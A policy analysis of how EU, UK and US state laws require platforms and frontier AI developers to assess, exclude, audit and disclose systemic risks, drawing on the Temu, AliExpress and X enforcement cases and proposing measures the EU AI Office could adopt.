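Some of the published risks concern AI directly. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessment added risks from people turning to AI when thinking about suicide, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Google has signed the Code, so the AI Office could ask whether its Model Reports list these harms as candidate risks. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere. At the time, it was under investigation over images made with its own chatbot, Grok.

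Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that models embedded in very large platforms meet the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A company that runs both a platform and a model might therefore say that its DSA assessment is enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can only work if the DSA assessment examines how the model and the platform amplify each other's risks. The presumption would also be a poor defence for a model that the company sells to other businesses, because most of the model's uses would fall outside the platform.

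### What the independent audits achieved

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) covers all 19 audits from the first cycle. Only X received negative opinions on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion because the Commission was investigating those platforms. Most of the other opinions were positive, some with comments.

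These results are compatible with Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, which reports that every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall result. The overall result covers every duty in the DSA, and a company could fail it by missing just one, so it is a poor guide to the quality of a risk assessment.

The positive opinions are also weak evidence that the assessments were good. Albert found that the auditors mostly reviewed procedure, checking whether a platform had documented a process and linked its risks to mitigations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that audits of other DSA duties at four platforms also lacked technical depth. Those auditors used methods from financial auditing, which suit systems that change little between inspections.

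Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing what the algorithm does. They cite earlier research on some TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", an error that an auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but did not produce it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its risk assessment duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation.

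Changing auditors does not always lead to a more lenient review. AliExpress also replaced its first auditor, KPMG, and was using FTI by 2026. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low", while FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough. But auditors continued to withhold opinions in the 2026 round. KPMG withheld them on several of TikTok's duties and Deloitte on seven areas at Shein, so the audits were least informative where the Commission already had concerns.

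### When the Commission rejects an assessment

The European Commission's decision against the online marketplace Temu is the most useful precedent for the AI Office. On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risk of illegal products. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. The assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu's own service, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly examine how Temu's recommender systems and influencer programmes could spread them.

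Besides reviewing Temu's documents, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. An AI provider that excludes a risk using only general literature is open to the same criticism, and the AI Office could check the exclusion by testing the model. But the precedent is not binding, because Article 34 of the DSA expressly requires platforms to assess risks "diligently", a word that Article 55 of the AI Act does not use.

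On 20 July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that the company also had to submit a plan to remedy its breach of the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

A company that names a risk can still be faulted for assessing it badly. Meta had added its own category for deception and fraud, but on 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements (*Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026)). Meta can still contest this finding.

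None of these cases settles what happens when a company wrongly decides that a risk is not systemic. The DSA's list of risks already included illegal products, so the Commission only had to show that Temu had assessed them poorly. The AI Office would have more to prove against an AI provider that had excluded a risk, because that risk is not on a similar list.

The Temu case was also slow. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October 2024 and imposed the fine 19 months later. It accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* reports that Temu then had four months to produce an interim risk assessment. The improved assessment will arrive more than two years after the case began. Providers would have replaced many AI models by then, so the AI Office would need to settle most disputes about excluded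 risks through dialogue.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives companies less freedom to choose which risks to assess. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, publishes "risk profiles" that link features of a service, such as livestreaming or private messaging, to particular harms. A service must take account of the profiles that apply to it and assess each kind of priority illegal content separately. Ofcom's first guidance, from December 2024, listed 17 kinds, including terrorism, fraud and intimate image abuse.

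Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service gives each kind of harm a risk level, which can be "negligible". Section 23 of the Act requires the service to keep a written record of all aspects of every risk assessment, including how it carried out the assessment. A service that thinks a harm will not occur therefore has to record that conclusion and the evidence for it, so Ofcom can tell whether the service considered the harm or overlooked it.

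Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can demand the records of a company's risk assessment and can appoint a "skilled person" to investigate and report. The Act does not require a yearly audit, and only the largest services have to publish a summary of their assessments. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, one of which asked for the site's risk assessment. Ofcom could impose the fine without proving that the site had misjudged any risk.

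Risk profiles work best for harms that a regulator already understands. A frontier model may create a danger that no profile mentions, so profiles could supplement the open search for risks under Measure 2.1 but not replace it.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 concern only catastrophic risks from frontier AI. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes the Illinois definition as covering mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage caused by weapons development, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Because the Illinois statute fixes the list of risks, a developer does not need to identify others or explain why it left out discrimination.

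Illinois requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has a similar rule. Under these laws, a developer that stopped covering a risk would probably have to tell the public why, whereas the Code would let it explain this to the AI Office alone.

Akerman, a law firm, points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois adds one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. They must also publish a redacted version of each audit report and keep the full one while the model is deployed and for five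 years afterwards, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). (Hoodline has the audits starting in 2027, but the law firms agree on 2028.)

The Illinois auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. The audit could reveal that a developer never ran a test it had promised, but it is less likely to reveal that the developer searched too narrowly for risks, because the law does not require a wider search.

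Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

| Law | Who fixes the list of risks | Written reasons for exclusions | Who checks | What is public |
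|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and the Code | The Code fixes four; the provider decides on the rest | Not expressly required | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| Digital Services Act | Article 34 fixes four categories; the platform chooses risks within them | Not expressly required; supporting documents kept for three years | Yearly auditor paid by the platform; Commission | Risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions |
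| Online Safety Act | The Act and Ofcom | Required in effect, through a recorded risk level for each kind of illegal content | Ofcom | Summaries from the largest services |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The statute | Not required | State authorities | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| SB 315 | The statute | Not required | State authorities; yearly independent auditor from 2028 | The same, plus redacted audit reports |

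### What the AI Office could adopt

The AI Office could publish its own risk profiles now. Measure 2.1 already requires Signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office, so the profiles would affect their assessments without any change to the Code. One profile might link long-term memory and companionship products to emotional dependence, and another might link recruitment agents to discrimination. A provider that excluded either risk would have to address the AI Office's reasons for listing it.

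The AI Office could also send every provider the same request under Article 91, asking which serious candidate risks it rejected, which essential characteristic each one lacked, and what the main evidence was. Like Ofcom's request to 4chan, this would quickly show which providers have no record. Where providers rely on general evidence, the AI Office could test a few of the models itself, as the Commission did with Temu's products.

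A yearly public overview of excluded risks would help too, if the AI Office protected confidential details. Watolla criticises the DSA's equivalent, the first report by the European Board for Digital Services, as largely a summary of what platforms and others had already published. The Board also disclaims any view on compliance in the report, and Liberties and EPD fear that platforms may take this as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough. The AI Office's overview would be more useful if it identified the reasons for exclusion that the Office had found unconvincing.

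Other improvements would need a change to the Code. It could expressly require providers to explain in the Model Report why they rejected candidate risks, to rate risks before and after safeguards on a common scale, and to publish a short list of the risks they excluded. It could also have external evaluators examine how providers chose their risks. These changes would bind only Signatories.

Legislators would have to amend the Act to make every provider undergo an audit or publish its full risk assessments. They would also have to amend it to fine providers for misleading the public, because Article 101 covers misleading answers to the Commission but not misleading statements to anyone else. If legislators add an audit, they should require auditors to test the model as well as read the file, and to give an opinion even when the Commission is investigating. A provider that replaces a critical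 auditor should have to explain why. The audit should also cover how the provider searches for risks, or a provider could pass by carefully following a framework that leaves out most risks.
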